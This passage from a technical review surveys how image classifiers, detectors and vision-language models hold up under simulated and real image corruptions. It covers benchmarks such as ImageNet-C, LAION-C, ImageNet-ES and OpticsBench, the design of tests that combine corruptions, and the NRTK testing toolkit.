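| Glitched | | | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Checkerboard | | | | 0.72 | 0.81 |
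| Shapes | | | | | 0.44 |

Most pairs of distortions agree closely. The weakest correlation, 0.44, is between stickers and shapes, which look alike to a person because both cover the object with clutter. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from two versions of BEiT-v2. The larger one ranks second of the 16 models on stickers but fifteenth on shapes, where even ResNet-50 is almost twice as accurate. Without the two BEiT models, the correlation is 0.97. A tester who had measured only the other 14 models would have thought it safe to drop one of the two distortions, and would have missed BEiT-v2's low accuracy on shapes.

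### Wider exposure or better generalisation

These results could mean that weak transfer was a problem of small networks that modern models have overcome, or that modern models saw more kinds of damage in training. Such exposure is enough to explain the high ImageNet-C scores, so those scores can't show whether robustness transfers. Exposure does not guarantee a high score, though, since the web-scale transformer that Zeng and colleagues tested averaged only 24.5% on ImageNet-C before adaptation.

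LAION-C is better evidence of generalisation because the models have probably seen few images with similar distortions. ViT-H was about 37 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on LAION-C, but they differ in size, design, image resolution and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the gap.

The amount of web data is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The two best models, EVA-G and EVA02-L, learned from roughly 30 and 38 million images, while ViT-H started from about 2 billion. EVA does benefit indirectly from web data, however, because it learns to reproduce features from a CLIP model. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) also found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of a model or its training set.

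The LAION-C researchers suggest that EVA does well on covered objects because it was trained to fill in hidden parts of images. If so, EVA benefits because its training resembles the test, the same pattern that Mintun and colleagues found with augmentations. BEiT was also trained on partly hidden images, and its results support this explanation on stickers but contradict it on shapes.

The 30-point gain from fine-tuning also shows that broad pretraining left much of the available robustness unlearned. The results are therefore consistent with the earlier finding that training on one corruption does little for dissimilar ones. They also show that a broadly trained model starts out much more robust to distortions it has not seen, though it can occasionally fail, as BEiT did, in ways that are not visible in its average score.

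### Vision-language models under graded corruption

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, are vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Newer tests cover later models. The broadest, *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), tested eleven open models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on 42 corruptions at three severities and on seven on/off changes such as mirroring. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which tests academic reasoning.

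A model can answer some questions without looking at the image, which hides the damage that a corruption does. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each model with no image. They call the difference between its clean accuracy and its accuracy without images its visual gain, and express each corruption's effect as a share of that gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{no image}}} \times 100\%.$$

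The visual gain averaged 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A corruption that lowered scores by 5 points on each would remove about 11% of this gain on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro.

Severe upsampling, which resamples the image at a larger size, did the most harm on MMBench, removing 66% of the visual gain on average. The largest loss for a single model was 34 points. Strong elastic transformation removed 54% of the gain and strong zoom blur 25%. Glass blur at its lowest severity lowered scores by 8.1 points, compared with only 1.6 for brightness reduction at its highest. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models tolerate changes in brightness, colour and noise much better than changes that move or resample small parts of the image.

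Some of their results have simpler explanations. Glass blur did more damage at low severity than at medium or high, perhaps only because its settings don't increase the damage steadily. Becker and colleagues found the same problem with elastic transformation in ImageNet-C. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points and mirroring it lowered them by 6.9, but both can change the correct answer to a question about left and right or make text unreadable. The samples were also small, with 869 questions for MMBench and 532 for MMMU-Pro, so one-point differences between settings mean little.

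The four families have different weak points. Under strong shot noise, Gemma lost 12.9 points and Qwen 5.1, while under strong pixelation InternVL lost 13.0 and Qwen 6.1. Saxena and colleagues compute mCE relative to the least accurate model. In their main comparison of nine models, the mCE ranking is close to the clean-accuracy ranking on both MMMU-Pro and MMBench, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 on each. The two mCE rankings correlate at only 0.18, so these models' robustness ranking on one task may not hold on another. InternVL3.5-14B, for example, is the most robust on MMMU-Pro but seventh on MMBench.

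Other work supports the finding that vision-language models tolerate noise fairly well. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) connected the language model GLM-5.3 to an image encoder and tested it on all 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 caused no measurable loss. On a smaller set of 180 questions, accuracy fell by 5.6 points at 0.25, 9.4 at 0.50 and 19.4 at 1.0. If those values use a 0-to-1 pixel scale, 0.50 is stronger than ImageNet-C's severity 5. The same noise also does less harm to larger images, because a network can average over more pixels. In *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), severity-5 noise lowered a LLaVA model's score on one set of questions by only 4.5 points, from 61.9 to 57.4.

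Questions that depend on fine detail are much more sensitive to image corruption. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests two models on aircraft types under Gaussian blur and salt-and-pepper noise, each at three strengths.

| Accuracy on aircraft types (%) | Clean | Medium blur | Strongest blur | 15% salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, multiple choice | 94.8 | 87.7 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
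| InternVL3, multiple choice | 85.5 | 80.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, true or false | 89.6 | 71.0 | 61.7 | 77.7 |
| InternVL3, true or false | 86.9 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 83.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL outperforms the other model at every blur level on multiple-choice questions. On true-or-false questions, it starts 3 points ahead but ends 21 points behind under the strongest blur, where its accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The images are the same in both formats, so the question format can reverse the ranking.

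Compression can also lower scores when the evidence is in small visual traces. *THEMIS* (2026) tests whether models can detect manipulated images in scientific papers. JPEG compression lowered GPT-5's score on images with copied and moved regions from 72.7 to 48.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 12.6 points on the same task but gained slightly on images spliced from different sources. Gaussian blur was the most damaging of the three degradations *THEMIS* tested. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), selective blurring of scientific figures lowered GPT-5.2's score from 91.6 to 88.9 when the model could infer the hidden part from the rest of the figure, and to 81.7 when it could not.

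Accuracy can also rise under mild corruption while the answers become less trustworthy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on 19 corruption types at five severities. They chose 849 questions from a pool of 4,000, favouring those on which corruption changed the answers of three small models, so their results exaggerate how often corruption changes answers. For each question, they measure the gap between the probability the model gives its chosen option and 1 if that option is right, or 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.5 on a blurred one. Its accuracy is unchanged, but the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.5, and a slightly stronger blur could change the answer.

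## Simulated corruptions against real camera and weather degradation

Almost every score so far comes from photographs degraded by software, but testers usually care about damage from real lenses, sensors or fog. Two large studies from 2020 reached opposite conclusions about whether robustness to simulated corruptions carries over to real photographs. They measured robustness differently, and their real photographs departed from ordinary ones in different ways.

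### Effective robustness

As with mCE, a good score on an altered test set may only reflect high clean accuracy. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model drops 5 points, from 80% on standard images to 75% on a shifted set. Another drops 14 points, from 90% to 76%, but still has the higher score on the shifted set.

They separate accuracy from robustness by fitting a line through models trained without any robustness method. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy that this line predicts on the shifted set for a model with accuracy $x$ on the standard set. Effective robustness is the accuracy beyond that prediction:

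$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Suppose, with invented predictions, that $\beta$ is 68% for the first model and 79% for the second, which gives them effective robustness of +7 and −3 points. Relative mCE has a similar purpose, but it compares each model's loss only with AlexNet's, while the line comes from 78 models and so reflects how losses normally change as accuracy rises.

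A training method can raise a model's effective robustness while lowering its accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted set that the method causes. On video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but a relative robustness of −8.5 points, because the training had lowered their accuracy on both the standard and shifted sets.

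"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" (2020) tested 204 classifiers in 213 conditions, including 38 image corruptions and seven natural shifts, which are test sets of unmodified images. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, which other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure. The paper measures effective robustness, the accuracy a model has on a shifted test set beyond what its standard ImageNet accuracy predicts. Among models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. Several models were highly robust to corruptions but gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2. Training on more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On ImageNetV2, a network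 trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.2.

Scores on some single corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to the natural shifts better than the average corruption score did. However, training networks with brightness changes or blur did not substantially improve their effective robustness on the new datasets.

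ImageNetV2 is a poor test of whether robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur, because it consists of ordinary photographs. The low correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNetV2 shows that corruption robustness does not help much on a newly collected set of such photographs, but it is weak evidence about how models perform with a dirty lens or in a dark scene.

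### Real blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 blurry photographs in 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They compared each network's error on these photographs with its average error on the four simulated blurs in ImageNet-C.

| Network | Error, simulated blur (%) | Error, real blur (%) |
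|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on 21,000 classes | 59 | 54.8 |
| ResNet-50 with attention layers | 62 | 56.5 |
| ResNet-50, speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 61 | 56.7 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

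Ranking the networks by error on simulated blur and by error on real blur gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Every change that lowered the error on simulated blur also lowered it on real blur, and adversarial training raised both. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did best, but it makes slightly more errors on clean images than the plain ResNet-50, so clean accuracy cannot explain its result. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that performance on ImageNet-C tracks robustness to real corruptions.

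But simulation overstated the gains. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on real blur. Used separately, AugMix and DeepAugment kept about 40% to 45% of their gains on real blur, while the larger network and the extra pretraining kept nearly two thirds. Choosing a network by its simulated results would still have been right.

With 1,000 pictures, an error rate can vary by about 1.6 points by chance, so the four networks between 54.2% and 54.8% are effectively tied. There are no sharp versions of the same pictures, so nobody can tell how much the blur reduced accuracy. The search returns whatever Flickr users called blurry, so the pictures may mix missed focus, camera shake and moving subjects.

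Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a real change of camera. They trained networks to recognise 20 types of business in Google StreetView pictures and tested them on pictures from an older camera system. The plain ResNet-50's error rose only from 27.2% to 28.6%. With each of four kinds of augmentation, the error rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points, and three of the four made the network worse on pictures from the newer camera. A change of country had a far larger effect, raising the error to 56.7% on pictures from France.

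### Resemblance as a possible reconciliation

Mintun and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. If robustness carries over only between similar image changes, simulated corruptions should predict performance only on real degradations that resemble them. Real blurry photographs resemble simulated blur, but the photographs in ImageNetV2 don't resemble any particular corruption.

Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on real degradations. A test would measure the distance between each real degradation and each simulated one, and check whether agreement is closer where the distance is smaller. Their distance measure needs both an original and an altered copy of each picture, so it could be used on photographs taken of existing images in a studio but not on the blurry Flickr pictures, which have no originals.

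### Photographing a screen under controlled light

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a collection of photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen. They photographed 2,000 pictures in a dark room, each with the ceiling lamps on and off. The camera either chose its own exposure or used fixed combinations of shutter speed, aperture and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the light it receives). The test half has 1,000 pictures and 27 fixed combinations.

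The longest exposure lasts 250 times as long as the shortest, the highest ISO is 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture admits about 10 times as much light as the narrowest. The brightest and darkest combinations therefore differ in brightness by a factor of about 160,000, so images at the extremes must be almost white or almost black. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 averaged 79.0% accuracy at the five best settings and 4.5% at the five worst. It scored 34.4% with automatic exposure and 86.3% on the original pictures.

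Baek and colleagues then fine-tuned ResNet-50 with different augmentations. For the last three rows, they replaced half of the training images with photographs from the other half of ImageNet-ES.

| Used in fine-tuning | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| The same, with colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| The same, with colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
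| Studio photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Studio photographs and colour changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Studio photographs, colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on real captures by 1.3 points. Training on studio photographs raised accuracy on real captures by 6.2 points and on ImageNet-C by only 0.8. This is probably because most of the variation in ImageNet-ES is in exposure, which ImageNet-C covers only through its brightness and contrast corruptions. Those corruptions also alter finished, well-exposed photographs, whereas a badly exposed photograph has lost detail that no later adjustment can restore.

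The fine-tuning used only 1,000 original pictures, five per class, which may be too few for heavy augmentation to help. Baek and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 released with *The Many Faces of Robustness*, which was fully trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. It scored 61.4% over the 27 manual settings, against 50.2% for the standard network, and 53.3% against 32.2% with automatic exposure. Baek and colleagues list the model as trained on the larger, 21,000-class ImageNet, so extra data may explain part of the gain. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that these augmentations generally harm accuracy on real captures.

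Models trained on much larger collections lost less. OpenCLIP-h, trained on 2 billion web images, lost 17 points, falling from 94.7% on the originals to 77.6% over the manual settings, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 36 points.

### Results that change with the capture set-up

A screen gives off its own light, unlike most photographed objects. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest using real objects or printed photographs instead. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of printed pictures. It covers six lighting conditions instead of two, according to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025).

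Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, photographed 20 of those pictures again in four ways, with two print sizes and two zoom settings, under five strengths of light. In the smaller print, each image pixel became one printed dot at 600 dots per inch, so a picture 500 pixels wide was about 2 cm wide. The larger print was 13 cm wide. They also photographed four scale models (a dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of light. The table shows accuracy with the camera's automatic exposure.

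| Captured images | Average of 12 networks (%) | ResNet-50 (%) | ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4 | 11.7 | 26.0 |
| 2 cm print, wide view | 53.9 | 20.0 | 64.3 |
| 2 cm print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 30.0 | 61.0 |
| 13 cm print, wide view | 86.3 | 70.0 | 71.0 |
| 13 cm print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 71.3 | 71.7 |
| Scale models | 62.5 | 50.0 | 66.7 |

Average accuracy on the same 20 pictures ranged from 28% to 88%, depending on how the researchers printed and photographed them. No simulation could predict all of these results, so a comparison of simulated and real degradation needs to describe the real set-up in full. Yuan and colleagues could not isolate the cause of the low scores on the released benchmark. They suggest lost detail in printing, different cameras and lenses, different lighting, or a light meter that set the exposure for a mostly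 white page and left the small picture too dark.

The benefit of augmentation varied just as much. DeepAugment and AugMix added 44 points on the small print in the wide view and less than 1 point on the large print when zoomed in. The small prints had lost fine detail and showed printing artifacts, which may be close to the texture damage these augmentations help with. The augmented network did not do worse in any set-up, which again differs from the fine-tuning result of Baek and colleagues.

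Conclusions about other remedies also changed. A method called Lens chooses the exposure that makes the classifier most confident. It beat automatic exposure by 21 points on the released benchmark, but trailed automatic exposure by 0.6 to 1.6 points on all four new sets of captures and by 11 points on the scale models. These are small samples. The scale models were four objects under three kinds of light, so the augmented network's 17-point advantage on them comes from two of twelve cases.

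### Lens aberrations

Even a well-focused lens spreads each point of light into a small shape, which changes with colour and position in the frame. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023) introduced the OpticsBench benchmark in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*. It replaces the uniform disc of ImageNet-C's defocus blur with shapes calculated from optics.

They start from the wavefront, the surface of a light wave as it leaves the lens. A perfect lens turns it into a sphere that closes in on one point. The errors of a real lens are a sum of standard shapes called Zernike polynomials $Z_k$, each with a strength $A_k$. Leaving out constant factors, the blur shape for one colour is

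$$h(u,v) = \left|\mathcal{F}\left\{P(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i \sum_k A_k Z_k(x,y)}\right\}\right|^2,$$

where $P$ is 1 inside the lens opening and 0 outside, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform. Different polynomials give different aberrations. Astigmatism stretches a point in one direction, coma gives it a tail like a comet's, and trefoil gives it three lobes. OpticsBench has these three and a mixture of defocus with spherical aberration, in which the edge and the centre of the lens focus at different distances.

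Müller, Braun and Keuper matched each blur shape to ImageNet-C's disc at each of the five severities, so any difference in accuracy should come mainly from the blur's shape, not its size. They ran 70 networks on a million blurred images. At the same severity, accuracy differed strongly between the optical blurs and the disc. The size of the difference varied from network to network, and the networks' rankings changed with the type of blur. They conclude that the disc is only a weak proxy for robustness to lens faults. Under the strongest astigmatism, ResNet-50 lost almost 65 points of accuracy compared with clean images, while the version trained with DeepAugment lost 52.

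The benefit of training on the optical blurs carried over only partly to other corruptions. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this training raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-50 by an average of 21.7 points on OpticsBench and 6.8 points on the ImageNet-C corruptions, but it didn't help with JPEG compression or contrast. Among all the blurs, accuracy rose least on ImageNet-C's disc blur, although the optical blurs had been matched to it in size.

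OpticsBench simulates lens blur by applying one blur shape to a whole image and one main aberration at a time, whereas a real lens mixes several aberrations and its blur changes from the centre to the corners. Müller and colleagues defend ignoring how far away objects are because all objects beyond a certain distance, several metres for a typical car camera, are almost equally blurred. A uniform blur is therefore a better model for distant vehicles than for objects close to the camera.

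### Real fog, rain and snow

The most direct comparison for weather is in *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which covers segmentation and object detection models. It plots scores on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness, against scores on the ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3. The correlation was positive, and it was strong when the simulated scores were averaged over all corruption types.

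That average includes noise, blur and compression, so its correlation with ACDC scores doesn't show that simulated fog looks like real fog. Some models may simply be better at the task overall, which could produce the same correlation. The result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because they removed the effect of clean accuracy before comparing models, while the ACDC and corruption scores both still include it. The raw correlation can still help a buyer choose among existing models.

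A correlation between models also doesn't measure how much accuracy they lose because of the weather. Measuring that loss requires clear and foggy photographs of the same place. A tester could then add simulated fog to the clear photographs and compare the drop in accuracy with the drop on the real foggy ones.

### Setting severity from a measured lens

A severity number predicts field performance better if it corresponds to a measured property of a camera. Becker and colleagues measure severity by comparing the damaged image with the original, which doesn't identify the lens or exposure that would cause such damage. They also point out that defocus, motion blur and smoothing by camera software can look alike but have different causes. Defocus depends on the lens opening and the distance to the subject, while motion blur depends on movement during the exposure. A detector that tolerates simulated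 Gaussian blur may therefore still fail on these kinds of blur.

The matching procedure in OpticsBench suggests one way to make the connection for blur. Among other measures, Müller and colleagues compared blurs by MTF50, the fineness of a striped pattern at which the blur halves the contrast between light and dark stripes. Camera engineers measure the same quantity on real lenses with printed test charts. For a uniform disc of radius $R$ pixels, the standard formula gives

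$$\mathrm{MTF}(\nu) = \left|\frac{2J_1(2\pi R\nu)}{2\pi R\nu}\right|, \qquad \mathrm{MTF50} \approx \frac{0.35}{R},$$

where $\nu$ is the number of stripe pairs per pixel and $J_1$ is a Bessel function, a standard curve that resembles a fading wave. ImageNet-C's defocus blur therefore has an MTF50 of about 0.12 at severity 1 ($R = 3$), 0.09 at severity 2 and 0.035 at severity 5. A tester whose lens measures 0.09 would choose severity 2.

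Blur has to be measured at the image size the network receives. Shrinking a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 224 also shrinks the blur about 18 times, so a lens fault that is obvious in the full picture may disappear. Cropping a small region around a distant vehicle instead keeps the blur at full size. Müller and colleagues note that real lens blur over a whole image is milder than the blur at ImageNet-C's higher severities, but that small objects such as distant pedestrians can suffer blur that severe. The right severity therefore depends on the size of the target in the frame as well as on the lens. Even at the right severity, matching MTF50 does not account for the shape of the blur.

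## Corruptions as factors in a military test plan

After matching severities to a camera, a tester still has to decide which corruptions to combine. Haze, vibration, sensor noise and video compression can all degrade a single frame from a drone over a harbour at dusk, but almost every result so far comes from images with one corruption each. The number of possible combinations grows so fast as corruptions are added that a test plan can cover only some of them.

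### Counting the conditions

Each of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C is a factor with six levels, which are "absent" and severities 1 to 5. Hendrycks and Dietterich test the 75 conditions in which exactly one type is present. With $k$ types present, the number of conditions is

$$\binom{15}{k}\,5^k,$$

because the tester chooses $k$ of the 15 types and then one of five severities for each. Summing over every $k$ from 0 to 15 gives $6^{15}$, the full factorial. The times below assume 1,000 test photographs and a detector that processes 100 images a second.

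| Types present | Conditions | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 13 minutes |
| 2 | 2,625 | 7 hours |
| 3 | 56,875 | 7 days |
| 4 | 853,125 | 99 days |
| Any number | about 4.7 × 10¹¹ | about 149,000 years |

A tester working in software can run all 2,625 corruption pairs overnight, but nobody can fly that many sorties, so field trials need a much shorter list. A full factorial test would waste most of its computing time. Each corruption type is present in five of every six conditions, so the average image would carry 12.5 corruptions and be unrecognisable.

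### Why a pairwise design finds failures but does not explain them

Testers who can't run every combination often use a pairwise covering design, in which every level of one factor meets every level of each other factor in at least one run. Each run covers many pairs, so the design can need far fewer runs than testing every combination. If each corruption type has six levels, any two types have 36 combinations of levels, so a design for all 15 types needs at least 36 runs, and probably more.

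A design that uses all levels equally often applies an average of 12.5 corruptions per run. The tester can limit how many are present at once, but the design then needs more runs. With at most four corruptions in an image, each run covers at most six of the 2,625 pairs, so the design needs at least 438 runs. With at most three it needs at least 875, and with at most two it needs at least 2,625.

The other drawback is that a covering design rarely shows why a run failed. In the example below, blur, haze and noise are each present or absent. Four runs cover every pair of levels, instead of the eight needed to test every combination. The accuracies are invented.

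| Run | Blur | Haze | Noise | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | 90 |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | 50 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 60 |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | 60 |

Blur with haze is the worst of these conditions, but two explanations fit all four results exactly. In the first, blur lowers accuracy by 20 points, haze by 20 and noise by 10, and the losses add up. In the second, each lowers accuracy by 15 points, and blur and haze together lower it by an extra 10. A fifth run with blur alone would distinguish them, since accuracy would be 70% under the first explanation and 75% under the second.

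The extra 10 points are an interaction. For corruptions A and B, it is

$$I = y_{AB} - y_A - y_B + y_0,$$

where $y_0$ is the accuracy with neither, $y_A$ and $y_B$ the accuracies with one, and $y_{AB}$ the accuracy with both. All four measurements have to share the same settings for everything else, which a minimal covering design does not provide. A pairwise design can also miss a failure that needs three corruptions at once. In the example, no run has blur, haze and noise together.

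The size of an interaction between two corruptions depends on how the tester expects their losses to combine. Suppose accuracy is 90% on clean images and 60% with blur alone or haze alone. If the losses add, the expected accuracy with both is 30%. If each corruption instead removes a third of the remaining accuracy, it is 40%. A measured accuracy of 35% is better than expected under the first rule and worse under the second, so testers should state their rule in the test plan before testing.

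### Why the order of application matters

Applying noise and then blur gives a different image from applying blur and then noise. ImageNet-C's mildest defocus blur replaces each pixel with the average of about 28 pixels in a disc of radius 3. Averaging 28 independent noise values divides their standard deviation by about 5.3. Gaussian noise at severity 3 has a standard deviation of 0.18, which falls to about 0.03 if the blur is applied second but stays at 0.18 if the blur is applied first. Counting both orders doubles the number of pairwise conditions to 5,250.

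The physics of a camera determines most of the order in which corruptions should be applied. Haze affects light before it reaches the lens, the lens blurs the image, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. Blur from noise-removal software belongs after the noise, so a tester has to know which kind of blur a corruption represents. Two uniform blurs give the same result in either order, except near the image's edges. Becker and colleagues point out that testers can record the order of a known sequence in the test protocol even when one effect hides another in the finished image.

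### Experiments on combined corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, trained classifiers on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and photographs of 388 people's faces. The training images were either clean or had one of six corruptions: reduced contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted brightness, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl. They tested the classifiers on 160 of the 1,950 possible ordered combinations of two to six corruptions.

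Accuracy on single corruptions was close to the ceiling, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images, and it fell with each corruption added. Accuracy was still far above chance (10% on CIFAR-10) on pairs but rarely exceeded it on combinations of five or six. Networks with ordinary training did not reach the ceiling on any pair, even those that destroy no information, such as inversion with rotation.

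The networks' losses on single corruptions predicted almost nothing about their losses on combinations. Each single loss was close to zero, so adding them up would have predicted a small loss for every combination. However, the experiment is harsher than a sensor test, because inversion and swirl do not resemble camera damage, and the networks had trained on each corruption alone but on no combination. Mason and colleagues got better results on most combinations by giving each corruption its own layers, which learn to undo it. With that method, someone must specify which corruptions are present, and results varied considerably between training runs.

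Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark in *RDumb*. It applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to every image, one after the other. Over time one corruption weakens as the other strengthens, as when fog turns to rain. Severity varies in steps of 0.25, giving 21 settings including zero. To measure the difficulty of each combination of corruptions and severities, Press and colleagues ran ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs for each, more than 463 million corrupted images in total. That total matches 210 ordered pairs of corruption types with 441 combinations of settings each.

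Press and colleagues measured the difficulty of every pair of corruptions rather than predicting it from single corruptions. They used the measurements to build long test sequences for evaluating test-time adaptation. An unadapted ResNet-50 keeps a nearly constant accuracy of about 34%, 17% or 2%, depending on the sequence. The table compares the 17% sequences with an older test that strings together the 15 single corruptions at severity 5.

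| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Single corruptions in sequence | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Re-estimated statistics | 31.5 | 27.9 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 1.4 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 |

ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values. It scored 2 points higher than EATA on single corruptions but collapsed on CCC. RDumb, which resets the network to its original weights at regular intervals, did best on both. The unadapted network did about equally well on the two tests, so difficulty does not explain the collapse. Length might explain it, because each CCC run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the single-corruption test. The comparison shows that a short test on single corruptions can mislead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of combining corruptions.

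*What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. One test of OpenVLA, one of these models, combined a lighting change with a camera view change. Removing only the lighting change lowered the estimated risk of failure by 0.04, removing only the view change lowered it by 0.19, and removing both lowered it by 0.86.

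These figures imply that the view change alone raised the risk by 0.82 and the lighting change alone by 0.67, so testing each corruption separately would have given plenty of warning. Adding the two predicts an increase of 1.49, which is impossible for a probability. The larger of the two is close to the estimated 0.86 and the measured 0.85. An engineer who fixed only one problem would have seen little benefit and might have wrongly concluded that the problem didn't matter. Another model, π0.5, was sensitive mainly to blur, and its losses were mostly additive.

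No single rule fits all of these results. A tester can measure the detector in question on a sample of corruption pairs and see which rule comes closer, "the losses add up" or "the worst corruption dominates." Mason and colleagues' results are a reason to include some pairs that both rules predict the detector will pass.

### The Natural Robustness Toolkit and JATIC

The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is a US defence programme that develops software for testing AI models. Its tools evaluate robustness, among other properties, according to *Analytic Tools*, a page from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). According to the office's 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems*, JATIC covers only model testing and started with image classification and object detection. The Pentagon renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office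 on 13 November 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that its existing programmes continue.

The office funded Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, an open-source Python package in JATIC's set of tools. Kitware, a US software company, reports that version 1.0.3 meets JATIC's Maturity Level I. A tester picks a "perturber", such as haze or vibration, and sets its parameters. The *NRTK Tutorial* for checkmaite, another test package that can run NRTK, describes "perturbation factories" that generate a series of perturbers of the same class with one or more parameters varied. These parameters serve as factors and their values as levels.

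RichardWebster and Veenhuis, two Kitware engineers, demonstrate the procedure in *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*. In their scenario, a tester must certify a drone's object detector for fog and rain. They ran a small YOLO11 detector on one aerial photograph and recorded its 23 detections. They then added haze at 30 strengths and water droplets at 15 counts, from 0 to 275, and measured how closely the new detections matched the originals.

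Average precision fell almost linearly as haze increased and reached zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small objects were much more vulnerable than medium-sized ones. The decline with droplets was less regular because it depended on where the drops landed, so RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend repeating the test with several random placements. They attribute part of the haze result to a depth map that makes the haze thickest at the horizon, but their haze test code supplies no depth map, and they say NRTK treats the scene as a flat plane without one.

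The demonstration uses one photograph for brevity. Its score measures consistency with the detector's results on the clean image, so a vehicle missed there cannot lower the score later. A real test needs many photographs with hand-labelled objects. It should also combine haze and droplets, since the scenario's fog and rain can occur on the same flight.

Kitware's *Validation and Trust* page for NRTK (2026) describes the toolkit's perturbations as "indicative rather than authoritative" and rules out using them as the only validation of a model or for precise predictions of field performance. As of February 2026, Kitware had verified that the programs work as designed and was still comparing their output with real degraded images. Kitware also warns that perturbations applied in sequence may not match effects that occur together, such as sensor noise and atmospheric blur.

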